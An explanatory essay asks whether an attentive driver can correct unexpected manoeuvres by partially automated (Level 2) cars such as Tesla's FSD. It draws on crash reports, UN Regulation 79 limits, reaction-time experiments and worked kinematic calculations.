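# Can a driver supervise a partially automated car that makes unexpected manoeuvres?

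## What a Level 2 driver must do, and the argument that this can be impossible

A Level 2 system both steers a car and controls its speed, while a human must watch the road at all times and correct the system when necessary. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard also known as J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A basic Level 2 system combines lane centring with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. More ambitious ones, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turn at junctions and stop at red lights. In both cases, the person in the driver's seat (the supervising driver) is the safeguard against the system's errors. The familiar worry is that drivers stop watching. A less familiar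 one is that the system can make a manoeuvre so fast, or so hard to foresee, that even an attentive driver cannot correct it in time.

A crash in China in December 2025 illustrates this worry. A Tesla owner was livestreaming a drive in his Model 3 when the car moved left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on. No one suffered critical injuries. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver crashes during livestream desmonstrating 'Full Self-Driving' features*, footage the owner later released shows that FSD was active and began the lane change. Nobody has established whether he was watching the road, and the livestream was probably a distraction. But even if he was watching, he could have prevented the crash only if he had time to notice the car moving left, judge that this was a mistake and not, say, the start of a detour round an obstacle, and steer back. Whether he had that time would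 depend on the speeds, the road and the system as well as on him.

### Who does what

J3016 treats driving as one task that includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events on the road. At Level 2, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the standard, the system steers and controls speed, and disengages immediately when the driver asks. The driver does the rest, which includes deciding whether to engage the system, supervising it, intervening as necessary to keep the car safe, and immediately taking over the whole task whenever the situation requires it. According to a chart for general readers in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

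Under this division, the system does not have to announce its mistakes. Koopman stresses in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the human is supposed to notice the problem unaided and prevent the crash.

A level also does not measure performance. SAE International defines each level by the roles that the design expects of the human and the system, whether or not they perform them. Tesla's safety submission for European approval, *Article 39*, uses this definition to argue that FSD can be technologically advanced and still be Level 2, because the classification reflects how the design divides responsibility. This is a fair reading of the standard. But classifying a system as Level 2 makes the driver responsible for correcting its errors without showing that any driver can.

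A driver can override the system by steering or using a pedal, and that action takes precedence over the system's command. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* reports that Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen agreed in a joint research project that a Level 2 car's motion should be predictable and repeatable, and that the driver's request should have priority at any time. But priority only determines whose command the car follows next. If the car is already half a metre over the centre line and still moving left, the driver has to stop that movement before reversing it. An override can also be unwise. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports federal findings that a driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Tesla's Autopilot (another Level 2 system), and the car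 crashed into a family's home.

Tellis compares Levels 2, 3 and 4 using a traffic-jam feature on a straight road, where debris falls from a truck ahead. At Level 2 the system need not recognise the debris, since watching for it is the driver's job, and the driver is not entitled to a warning that it is time to take over. At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task within the conditions it was designed for. The human may stop monitoring the road, but the system must recognise that it is approaching the limit of those conditions and alert the human early enough for a takeover. At Level 4 the system must bring the car to a safe place itself, and it should refuse a driver's attempt to take control if the handover would be dangerous. Some driverless cars have no fixed controls for a human to use. The Cybercab, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has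 no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### The argument

Two quantities do most of the work. The time available runs from the first perceptible sign of an error to the last moment at which a correction still prevents harm. The time needed is what a driver takes to notice the error, judge it to be one, and begin an effective correction. The argument can then be put as follows:

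1. The system has the authority to command a dangerous manoeuvre.
2. In some situations in which it does so, the time available is short.
3. In some of those situations, the time needed is longer than the time available, even for an attentive driver.
4. No warning or display closes the gap.

Therefore, attention alone does not make the system safe.

The phrase "some of those situations" matters because the premises have to be true of the same event. Even if certain errors leave little time and certain drivers are slow, the slow responses might all be to errors that leave plenty of time. Koopman thinks the premises are sometimes true together. He lists sudden swerves, sudden dramatic acceleration and braking too quick for an ordinary driver to compensate for, and he classes these as design defects for which the supervisor deserves no blame. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, raised the same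 possibility when it opened an investigation of FSD with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), asking whether certain unexpected inputs "forestall the driver's supervision".

To challenge premise 1, an engineer would have to show that some limit, which the driving software cannot exceed, keeps every possible command correctable. Partial limits of this kind exist. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems restricts how hard a Level 2 system may accelerate the car sideways, and Tesla has asked for permission to exceed that restriction. To support its request, Tesla reports that sideways accelerations of 3 m/s² or more are 55 to 75% less frequent under FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

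Yet even a strict limit on sideways acceleration prevents only violent swerves. A gentle lane change into oncoming traffic is the same movement as one into an empty lane, so a system with the authority to make one can also make the other, unless an independent mechanism reliably distinguishes the two lanes. Premise 1 is therefore very hard to deny for systems that change lanes and turn at junctions, but it is an open question whether it holds for a system that only nudges the car back towards the middle of its lane with little force.

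Premise 2 concerns distances and speeds. Refuting it would require showing that every error a system can make leaves a comfortable interval, even on a narrow road with an oncoming car, so one well-measured exception is enough to uphold the premise.

Testing premise 3 requires experiments in which attentive drivers meet a fault they do not expect. Average response times cannot settle it, because the premise is true even if only one driver in ten fails to respond in time. Refuting it would require evidence that even the slowest attentive drivers respond in time in the situations specified in premise 2, not just in easier ones.

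Premise 4 is the one that better design might make false. A system cannot alert the driver to an error it has not detected, but it could display the path it is about to follow, so that the driver learns of a lane change before the wheels turn. The evidence would be a trial in which drivers without the display correct some errors too late and drivers with it correct all of them in time.

A defender of Level 2 can also accept all four premises but resist the practical conclusion, because the driver could switch the system off wherever the margins are thin. This reply works only where the driver can foresee the errors. A system that does not try to detect traffic lights has what Koopman calls a limitation, a boundary that the driver understands and can plan around. If the system stops at almost every light, the driver cannot tell which light to switch it off for. Koopman suggests that this second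 system is arguably more dangerous.

### Kinds of error and kinds of lateness

Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, recounts a crash that comes close to what the argument describes. Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving car division, was on residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area with FSD driving his Model X. As Electrek retells it, the car entered a turn, the steering wheel jerked erratically and the car slowed without warning. He grabbed the wheel but could not recover, and the car hit a concrete wall. TechRadar's *That's where the danger lies* gives the same sequence, in which he turned the wheel to take over but was too late. Both retellings rest on his own account, so they warrant some caution.

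If the account is right, the crash began with a wrong input, meaning a steering, braking or acceleration command that the system should not have given. In a failure to act, the system omits a needed response. In March 2026 a Model 3 under FSD drove through the lowered barriers of a rail crossing near Los Angeles at about 37 km/h, and the system did not brake, according to ITC.ua's *Tesla на "автопілоті" FSD протаранила шлагбаум залізничного переїзду*. A driver who is looking ahead can see a lowered barrier and prepare to brake, and has only to decide when the system should already have braked. Before a wrong input, the road may be clear, with nothing to prepare the driver for what the car is about to do.

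Some errors are hard to classify as omissions or wrong inputs. A car that starts to brake for a red light and then drives on has failed to stop, which sounds like an omission. A workable test is whether the danger would have arisen if the system had kept to its last command. This car would have stopped at the line if it had kept braking, so the change of command created the danger and the error is a wrong input. It is also a difficult error for the driver, because the initial braking is good evidence that the system has registered the light, and the first sign to the contrary comes only when the braking ends.

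Autoblog.nl's *Gebruik jij Tesla FSD?* reports a similar case from August 2026. The motoring journalist Lei Xing was in his Tesla when it slowed for a rail crossing with flashing lights and a train approaching, then seemed about to continue. The car was doing about 14 km/h, and Xing braked in time. So a watching driver can still have enough time to correct a deceptive wrong input like this, at least at low speed.

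If a car holds its steering angle as a bend tightens, the error is a failure to act rather than a wrong input, because the wheel stays still and the danger comes from the system keeping to its last command. In right-hand traffic, a car that does this in a right-hand bend runs wide towards the oncoming lane, and its driver may have no more time to react than after a swerve. Failures to act therefore don't always give the driver more time than wrong inputs do. The driver's first clue in the bend is a growing mismatch between the car's path and the road, whereas in a swerve it is the movement of the wheel and the car.

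Errors also differ in whether the system warns the driver about them. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the error and so gives no warning. By Krikorian's account, his crash began with a silent failure. A warning helps only if it comes early enough. In a crash in China that killed three students, the system detected a lane closure and issued a warning, but the driver took control too late, according to a news report collected in OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025). An investigator therefore cannot conclude from a warning alone that the driver had time to respond.

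On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators have not confirmed that the system was on. If he was asleep, the crash does not support premise 3, which concerns drivers who are paying attention.

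Many cases fall somewhere between a sleeping driver and an alert one. The driver at the rail crossing near Los Angeles braked at roughly the moment of impact, which is equally consistent with having looked away and with watching and waiting for the car to brake. Even Krikorian's case is unclear. In the passage of his essay that appears on Readwise, a service for saving and sharing excerpts, he writes that he had his hands on the wheel and did not think he was complacent, yet he also says the danger comes from machines that work almost perfectly, because people learn to overtrust them. A driver with his hands on the wheel is in a position to act quickly but may not expect to have to.

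### A weak claim and a strong one

The four premises support only the claim that a Level 2 system can make an error that a watching driver cannot correct in time. One sound case is enough to establish this. Showing that such errors happen often enough to make supervision an inadequate safeguard would also require their rate and a standard for judging what rate is too high.

Ordinary driving also contains events that nobody can correct, such as a tyre bursting or another car swerving across the centre line. We do not conclude from these that human drivers are an inadequate safeguard, which is a good reason not to infer the strong claim directly from the weak one. The weak claim still matters, though. Manufacturers keep burst tyres rare by making better tyres, and telling motorists to watch their tyres more closely would not help. If some Level 2 errors are equally beyond correction, the designer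 has to make them rare, because the driver cannot make up for them by paying attention.

Tesla's crash data do not show how often FSD makes errors that a driver cannot correct. Tesla reports that major collisions are 40 to 69% less frequent under FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road, and that FSD covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against the idea that supervised automation makes driving more dangerous overall. But the rates describe the driver and the system together, so a low rate might mean that the system seldom errs, or that it errs often and drivers catch it. A large fall in ordinary crashes could also hide a smaller number of new ones that no driver could have prevented. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day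 or the complexity of the situation, any of which may influence when people choose to use FSD, and it describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

Individual crashes are no easier to interpret. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla on Route 55 in New Jersey left the road to the left, crossed a grass median, struck a tree and hit an SUV head-on in the opposing lanes, killing the SUV's driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's data listed its driver assistance as engaged. That status means only that the system was operating at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* points out that this does not establish that the system was steering when the car crossed the median, since the driver may already have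 taken over. The state police say that the driver lost control. Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information. The public entry is therefore consistent with a wrong input from the system that the driver could not correct, an override that went badly, or a driver who was steering alone. To count such a crash for or against the strong claim, an investigator would need to know what the system commanded, what the driver did, and in what order, to within a fraction of a second.

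## The time available and the time needed

A driver can correct a wrong input only if the time needed is shorter than the time available. Mechanics gives a rough figure for the time available, and experiments with drivers give one for the time needed. For a moderate steering error on an ordinary road, both are about a second, so a difference of a few tenths of a second determines whether the car stays in its lane.

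### How quickly a car leaves its lane

Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane on a straight road when the system begins to steer it to one side. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant *a* metres per second squared (m/s²), it moves ½*at*² metres sideways in *t* seconds. The error therefore starts small and then grows quickly. At 1 m/s², the car has moved about 12 cm after half a second, 50 cm after one second and more than a metre after a second and a half.

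A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of space on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², its tyres reach the line in about 1.3 s, and at 3 m/s² in about 0.7 s. In a 3 m lane, the space shrinks to 0.55 m and the times to about 1.0 s and 0.6 s. These times start when the car begins to move sideways, so the driver, who is unlikely to notice the first few centimetres, probably has less time to react.

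Speed does not appear in the formula, but it affects sideways acceleration, which grows roughly with the square of speed for the same steering angle. A small movement of the wheel that produces 1 m/s² at 50 km/h therefore produces about 4 m/s² at 100 km/h.

A car in a bend must accelerate sideways just to stay in its lane. At 80 km/h in a bend with a radius of 250 m, it needs about 2 m/s². If the system straightens the wheel, the car goes straight while the lane curves away. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates outward at about 2 m/s² and reaches the line in about 0.9 s.

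### The limits in UN Regulation 79

The accelerations of 1 and 3 m/s² correspond to legal limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which governs steering equipment, sets three limits on systems that keep a car in its lane:

- The system may accelerate a car sideways at no more than 3 m/s².
- The sideways jerk, which is the rate at which that acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second.
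- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons at the wheel, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

During an automated lane change, the system may add at most 1 m/s² to the sideways acceleration that the curve of the lane already requires, and the total must stay within 3 m/s². A car that accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for the first half of a 3.5 m lane change, and slows at the same rate for the second half, finishes in under four seconds. If the system starts such a lane change towards an occupied lane, the driver may have 1.3 s before the tyres reach the line, even though the acceleration is within the limit.

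The limit on jerk does not help against an error of 1 m/s². It allows an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second, so the acceleration can change by 2.5 m/s² in that time, and the full error can begin almost at once. The limit does slow down a larger error. If the acceleration builds evenly to 3 m/s², the tyres reach the line after about 1.0 s instead of 0.7 s. If it jumps to 2.5 m/s² and reaches 3 m/s² half a second later, which the averaging also allows, they reach it after about 0.8 s.

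None of the limits prevents the system from straightening the wheel in a bend, since this reduces the car's sideways acceleration. The regulation also defines the ceiling on sideways acceleration as the maximum up to which the function "is designed to operate", which does not establish what the steering motor would do after a software fault. The limit on override force means that a driver who has decided to steer back should rarely lack the strength to do so, and the difficulty is deciding soon enough.

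The 2018 text also sets timing rules for lane changes, which help the driver more than the limits on acceleration do. The driver must start the lane change by switching on the indicator. After that, the car may not begin to move sideways for at least one second, and its front tyre may not touch the line for at least three seconds. A driver who has just requested a lane change to the left is not surprised when the car moves left. The driver can activate the function only on a road that has a physical barrier between opposing traffic and excludes pedestrians and cyclists. These rules cover only lane changes that the driver commands. The 2018 revision expressly excluded systems that decide on and carry out a lane change without confirmation, pending separate provisions.

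These limits apply in only some markets. In April 2026 GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, listed 52 parties that apply Regulation 79, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. The United States, Canada, China, India and South Korea were not on the list. Krikorian's crash in California and the livestreamed crash in China therefore both happened where the regulation does not apply.

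The figures above date from 2018, and the United Nations has amended the regulation many times since. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of amendments in force between January 2022 and September 2025 mention no change to the three limits, but some entries have no summary. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) records a proposal from AVERE, an association that promotes electric vehicles, to raise the maximum for cars to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h in mild, reasonably dry weather. A German study from 2023 still gives the maximum as 3 m/s², which suggests that the proposal had not been adopted by then.

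UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) matters more for more advanced systems. It covers Level 2 systems that may "function beyond the limitations" of Regulation 79, and applies to any steering function that a manufacturer declares to be part of such a system, even one already approved under Regulation 79. The numbers in Regulation 79 are therefore best read as limits on simple lane keeping and driver-commanded lane changes, and only as a benchmark for systems that plan their own manoeuvres.

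### What the driver has to do first

Before a car begins to recover, its driver has to perceive that something has changed, recognise the change as a danger, decide what to do, move a hand or foot, and operate the control. The car then takes a moment to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a preprint from the technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, reports measured values for several of these stages. It was written to give courts better data on how drivers react when a Level 2 system makes an error.

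Processing the information and choosing a response takes 0.45 s on average, ranging from 0.22 s at the 2nd percentile to 0.58 s at the 98th. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake usually takes another 0.15 to 0.3 s. A driver who steers instead of braking avoids that delay, but one whose hands are off the wheel needs about 0.3 s to put them back, according to an experiment by Damböck that the preprint cites. The participants in that experiment were also busy with another task, so the figure may differ for an attentive driver. Drivers can turn the wheel at no more than about 400 degrees per second, so a quarter turn adds at least 0.2 s.

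Recognition varies far more in duration than these stages do. Koopman says the time from when a problem becomes perceptible to the start of a response is a fraction of a second in the best case, but can easily reach tens of seconds when a complex situation calls for thought.

The Ingolstadt researchers draw on several reviews, the most comprehensive of which, by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, compared 160 international sources. It found that drivers who expect to have to brake do so in about 0.7 s, while surprised drivers take 1.0 to 1.5 s. Steering responses are 0.1 to 0.2 s quicker than braking responses, and urgency typically changes the time for either by 0.2 to 0.3 s. From these results, the researchers derive a range of 0.6 to 1.2 s for steering and 0.8 to 1.3 s for braking in an emergency that is both urgent and surprising.

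But those ranges come from people who were driving by hand. A supervising driver is not already making small steering corrections, may not be holding the wheel, and has some reason to expect the system to handle the problem. Young and colleagues found that when a Level 2 system failed to react to a braking vehicle ahead, drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 s longer to brake than in manual driving. However, another study cited in the preprint found that drivers who knew a system's limits and had experience with it could brake as promptly as in manual driving, so partial automation does not always seem to slow drivers. Experience should help most with errors that follow a pattern, because the driver can learn where to expect them.

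An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to the steering errors at issue here. On a straight road, a sudden strong crosswind pushed the car out of its lane towards oncoming traffic, and the partially automated system did not prevent it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports that drivers using the system took an average of 1.27 s to begin steering (standard deviation 0.61 s), while drivers steering manually took 0.69 s (standard deviation 0.30 s). Doing something else at the same time delayed steering by up to 0.3 s.

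The difference between the averages is 0.58 s. If Damböck's 0.3 s applies, putting the hands back on the wheel accounts for about half of it. The rest is probably slower recognition, or waiting to see whether the system will correct the drift.

A crosswind pushes the car from outside and the system fails to counter it, which differs from the system making a wrong input. A gust also gives drivers an obvious reason to expect that the car needs steering. They have no such clue when the system itself turns the steering wheel on a calm day, so 1.27 s might be too low for that case. However, a turning steering wheel could alert a driver whose hands are resting on it sooner than a drifting car would. In the Ingolstadt researchers' own simulator test, in which the car ran wide in a bend, steering responses took between 1.18 and 1.74 s, so more than one experiment supports a figure well above one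 second.

### Responses to silent failures

Drivers respond sooner when they have less time, so a single response time cannot be applied as is to every error. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. In their simulator, the car steered itself round a bend with a radius of 80 m. At a preset moment in each 15 s trial, a constant steering bias began to carry the car towards one edge of the road, and no alert sounded. The bias ranged from negligible to urgent across trials, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

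The researchers graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody intervened. They then measured how much of that time was left when the driver took over. A straight line fitted the averages well:

time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time until the car would leave the lane

If the car would leave its lane in 3 s, the average driver takes over after 1.6 s, with 1.4 s left. If it would leave in 4.7 s, the average driver takes over after about 2.7 s. With each extra second available, drivers take over 0.64 s later, so the safety margin grows by only 0.36 s.

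Drivers may act once the evidence of an error has built up to a threshold, an explanation Mole and colleagues think plausible. The evidence builds up faster when the deviation is larger. Similar models have had some success with braking. Drivers respond later when adaptive cruise control fails silently than they do in manual driving, and Piccinini and colleagues reproduced this delay with two versions of such a model. In one, evidence builds up more slowly under automation. In the other, drivers discount whatever change they expect the system to produce, so only the unexpected part counts as evidence.

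This is partly encouraging for supervision. If the same trend still held for an error that would take the car to the lane boundary in 1.3 s, the average driver would respond after about 0.5 s, early enough to keep the car in its lane and much faster than the 1.27 s in the crosswind experiment. In the trials without a distracting task, drivers always took over while the car was still within the lane boundaries. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%.

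However, the experiment was favourable to the driver in two ways. Every trial contained a bias, and the participants' only job was to keep the car within the road edges, so they had good reason to expect trouble within seconds, unlike a driver whose system has worked well for months. The simulation also represented the car as a single point, whereas half of a real car would already be over the line when its centre reached it.

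Even a task that leaves drivers' eyes free to watch the road can take some of their attention away from it. When participants also had to listen for target letters, they took over with about 0.1 s less to spare. They also turned the wheel about 12% less than drivers without the task did at the same level of urgency.

Mole and colleagues also report that their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads. This is consistent with the good results in the simulator, because the model includes the spread of responses as well as their average, and a road can leave less room for a late response than their simulator did.

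### A steering error, from start to recovery

To compare the two times, suppose again that the system accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² from the centre of a 3.5 m lane. After *t* seconds, the driver responds, ending the system's command, and steers the car back at 3 m/s².

A driver who responds after 0.69 s, the average for manual steering in the crosswind experiment, begins to correct when the car has drifted 0.24 m and is moving sideways at 0.69 m/s. The correction takes 0.23 s to stop the drift, and the car moves another 0.08 m in that time. In total the car drifts 0.32 m and stays well inside the lane.

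Drivers take an average of 1.27 s to respond under partial automation. By then, the car has drifted 0.81 m, its tyres are at the line, and it is moving sideways at 1.27 m/s. It drifts another 0.27 m before the driver's correction stops the sideways movement. The total drift is about 1.08 m, which puts the edge of the car 28 cm over the line.

In general, for an error of *a* and a correction of *b* that begins after time *t*, the car drifts at most ½*at*² × (1 + *a*/*b*). The *a*/*b* term accounts for the sideways speed that the driver still has to remove after beginning to respond. The time available therefore ends before the tyres reach the line. In this example, the driver has to begin correcting within 1.1 s of the start of the error to keep the car in its lane, although the tyres would not touch the line until 1.3 s.

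The table repeats the calculation for gentler and harsher errors, always with a correction of 3 m/s².

| Sideways error | Tyres reach the line | Latest start of correction | Furthest drift, 0.69 s response | Furthest drift, 1.27 s response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.7 s | 0.14 m | 0.47 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.1 s | 0.32 m | 1.08 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 0.79 m | 2.69 m |
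| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 0.5 s | 1.43 m | 4.84 m |

Both drivers stay in the lane at 0.5 m/s², but neither does at 3 m/s². The first result supports the view that supervision can work for a system with little control authority. The largest drifts in the table are probably too large, since drivers respond sooner to a harsh error than to a mild one. But at 3 m/s² a driver must still begin correcting within about half a second to stay in the lane, which is quicker than the fastest steering response in the range for urgent and surprising events, even for people already steering by hand.

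Steering back harder does not help much. If the driver who responds after 1.27 s corrects at 6 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the furthest drift falls by 13 cm. Responding a tenth of a second sooner reduces it by 16 cm. No correction, however hard, could keep this car off the line, because the car reached it before the driver began to steer back. A violent correction can also throw the car across its lane and out of the other side.

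The example is too favourable to the driver in one respect, because it assumes the correction reaches full strength instantly. In Mole and colleagues' simulator, the steering wheel took 0.64 s on average to reach its furthest point after the driver took over. If the correction builds evenly over that period, the drift grows to about 0.61 m for a response after 0.69 s and 1.62 m for one after 1.27 s. When drivers had half as much time left at takeover, their first steering movement was also about 80% larger.

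It is too harsh in another way, because crossing a line is not necessarily a crash. If an oncoming car of the same width is in the centre of its own lane, the gap between the two cars is 1.6 m. With an instant correction, the driver who responds after 1.27 s misses the oncoming car by about half a metre. With the more gradual correction, the car drifts 1.62 m, which closes the gap, and the cars touch if they are alongside each other at that moment. On the other side of the lane there may be a soft verge or a concrete wall 20 cm beyond the line. Whether the same response to the same error is early enough therefore depends on the road.

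### A car that sets off on a red light

The same formula works for errors of speed. Suppose a Level 2 system is waiting at a red light and wrongly pulls away at 2 m/s². The driver brakes after 1.5 s, the upper end of the German review's range for surprised drivers. By then the car has moved 2.25 m and is travelling at 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the car takes another half second and 0.75 m to stop, so it ends up 3 m past its starting point. This is hard braking, above the 5 m/s² in UNECE's definition of an imminent collision, which is one that braking at less than that rate cannot avoid.

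The car accelerates twice as hard as in the steering example, but it has more room. If the nearest lane of crossing traffic begins 8 m ahead, the driver can wait 2.4 s before braking and still stop short of it. The average driver, and many slower ones, should manage that. But if a pedestrian crossing is 2 m ahead, the front of the car reaches it after 1.4 s, before the average driver has touched the brake.

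The result is sensitive to delay here as well. A driver who first looks up to check whether the light has changed, and brakes after 2.5 s, stops 8.3 m past the starting point. The extra second nearly triples the distance and puts the car in the crossing traffic.

### Why an average is the wrong figure

The worked examples so far have used average response times, but drivers who respond more slowly than average are more likely to crash. In the crosswind experiment, the standard deviation of response times under partial automation was 0.61 s, almost half the average. Because drift grows with the square of the response time, responding half a second later than average adds more drift than responding half a second earlier prevents. If every driver in that experiment met the same 1 m/s² error, their furthest drifts would average 1.32 m, rather than the 1.08 m calculated from the average response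 time.

To estimate how many drivers would be late, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, and a log-normal curve is a common choice for data of this kind. Fitting such a curve to the reported averages and standard deviations gives these estimates for an error of 1 m/s² and an instant correction of 3 m/s²:

- About 54% of drivers using the system respond too late to stay in the lane, compared with about 9% of those steering manually.
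- About 25% respond too late to miss an oncoming car 1.6 m away, compared with about 2%.
- The slowest tenth of drivers using the system take more than 2 s and drift at least 2.8 m, most of the way into the oncoming lane. The slowest tenth of manual drivers take at least 1.1 s, and the quickest of them only just stay in their own lane.

These percentages are only illustrative, because they apply response times to a crosswind to a steering error and depend on the assumed curve. They still make it hard to maintain that drivers always have enough time. For the 25% to fall almost to zero, attentive drivers would have to respond to a wrong input much more quickly and consistently than they responded to the crosswind. The simulator results of Mole and colleagues suggest that people can do this when they expect a failure every few seconds. Premise 3, the claim that even an attentive driver sometimes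 needs more time than the error leaves, depends mainly on whether people can also do it when they expect no failure.

A driver who responds promptly to one failure may respond late to the next. Mole and colleagues found that about 61% of the variation in how much time was left at takeover came from differences between responses by the same driver, and only about 35% from differences between drivers. Testing drivers and excluding the slow ones would therefore not eliminate slow responses. A driver's record of successful interventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially if the car's errors so far have been mild.

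Comparing two designs by their average takeover times can also be misleading. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, cited by Mole and colleagues, showed that a change in conditions that hardly affects the typical takeover time can affect the slowest responses much more. Small experiments are poorly suited to detecting this. The Ingolstadt study had 32 participants, a normal number for a simulator study. If one driver in fifty would respond too late to a particular error, a sample of that size has about an even chance of including no such driver.

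## Why a watching driver may not recognise a wrong manoeuvre

People who expect a steering error every few seconds, as participants did in Mole and colleagues' simulator, usually correct it in good time. In ordinary driving, nearly everything a Level 2 system does is right, so when the car starts to move left, the driver has to work out whether this is one of the rare mistakes. Until then, the driver has no reason to correct the movement.

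### Unexpected manoeuvres and fast ones

A manoeuvre is unexpected when it differs from what the driver predicted the system would do, and the less probable the driver thought it, the more unexpected it is. In *Great expectations*, Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson (2018) describe driving as a process in which the brain continually predicts what the senses will register and keeps the difference between prediction and input small, either by acting or by changing the prediction. Someone driving by hand who feels the car drift left will usually steer right. A supervising driver who feels the same drift may instead change the prediction and conclude that the car must be going round something.

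Unexpectedness is separate from speed. If a lorry ahead brakes hard and the car brakes hard behind it, the manoeuvre is fast but the driver expects it. A lane change into the oncoming lane may take four seconds and still be completely unexpected. Drivers have less time to respond to a fast manoeuvre, and an unexpected manoeuvre takes them longer to respond to. They can therefore be unable to correct even a slow error in time if they do not recognise it as an error until late in the manoeuvre.

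An unexpected manoeuvre may be the right one, as when the car steers round debris the driver has not noticed. Drivers can also learn to expect a wrong manoeuvre. If a car drifts towards the same motorway exit every morning, its owner will soon start holding the wheel firmly there.

### What the driver can see

According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of silent failures at Level 2, drivers have to perceive the situation, comprehend it and project how it will develop before they can choose and carry out a response. Projection is particularly hard for supervising drivers because they see the car's motion without knowing the plan behind it, whereas drivers who steer have chosen the path themselves. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that automation removes the predictive signal that active steering provides, which leaves drivers less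 certain of the car's path. This might explain why participants looked further ahead when they were not steering.

A driver can tell little from the start of a manoeuvre. A car that has moved 12 cm to the left may be giving a parked van more room or crossing into the oncoming lane. Mole and colleagues suggest that errors like those they simulated could realistically occur when the system fails to detect one edge of its lane and follows some other marking on the road. The car may then steer as smoothly as it did when following the correct line.

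In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car silently follows a path that leads into the side of a motorcycle. The steering itself can look normal, so to see the danger, the driver must predict the paths of both vehicles and realise that they meet.

A driver who waits can more easily tell whether a manoeuvre is wrong, because right and wrong manoeuvres look less alike the longer they go on, and the system may correct itself in the meantime. But waiting leaves less time to intervene. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers, most of whom acted before the hazard forced them to. The delay is consistent with drivers waiting for the car to act, although some of it may be the time they needed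 to put their hands back on the wheel.

### Stepping in too early or too late

The driver has to decide whether to override the car without being sure that its manoeuvre is wrong. A needless override may jolt the passengers or steer the car into the pothole it was avoiding, while a late one may kill someone.

Suppose the car begins to accelerate left at 1 m/s² from the centre of its lane on a two-lane road. As calculated earlier, the driver must begin correcting within 1.1 s to keep the car in the lane. If choosing and beginning a response takes 0.5 s, the driver has 0.6 s to judge the manoeuvre wrong, during which the car moves 18 cm.

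Suppose a needless override does 1 unit of harm, a late one does 1,000 units, and one that corrects an error in time does none. If *p* is the probability that the manoeuvre is wrong, the expected harm is 1,000*p* if the driver lets the car continue and 1 − *p* if the driver overrides. The driver should therefore override once *p* exceeds about 0.1%.

Suppose that one leftward movement in 1,000 is an error, and that what the driver sees in the first 0.6 s is five times as likely during an error as during a correct manoeuvre. By Bayes' rule, the probability *p* that the movement is an error is then about 0.5%. Letting the car continue has an expected loss of 5 units, so the driver should override, which keeps the car in its lane.

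Now suppose the manufacturer improves the system so that only one leftward movement in 10,000 is an error. The same 18 cm then gives a *p* of about 0.05%. The expected loss from letting the car continue is 0.5 units, so the driver should not override yet. After one second the car has moved 50 cm, and the evidence might be 100 times as likely during an error as during a correct manoeuvre. This raises *p* to about 1%, and the driver should override, but the correction begins only at 1.5 s. If the driver steers back at 3 m/s², the car drifts 1.5 m in total. That puts it 70 cm over the line and within 10 cm of an oncoming car centred in its lane.

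In a million leftward movements, the driver corrects all 1,000 of the original system's errors in time, but corrects all 100 of the improved system's errors too late. With both systems, the driver is attentive and weighs the consequences correctly.

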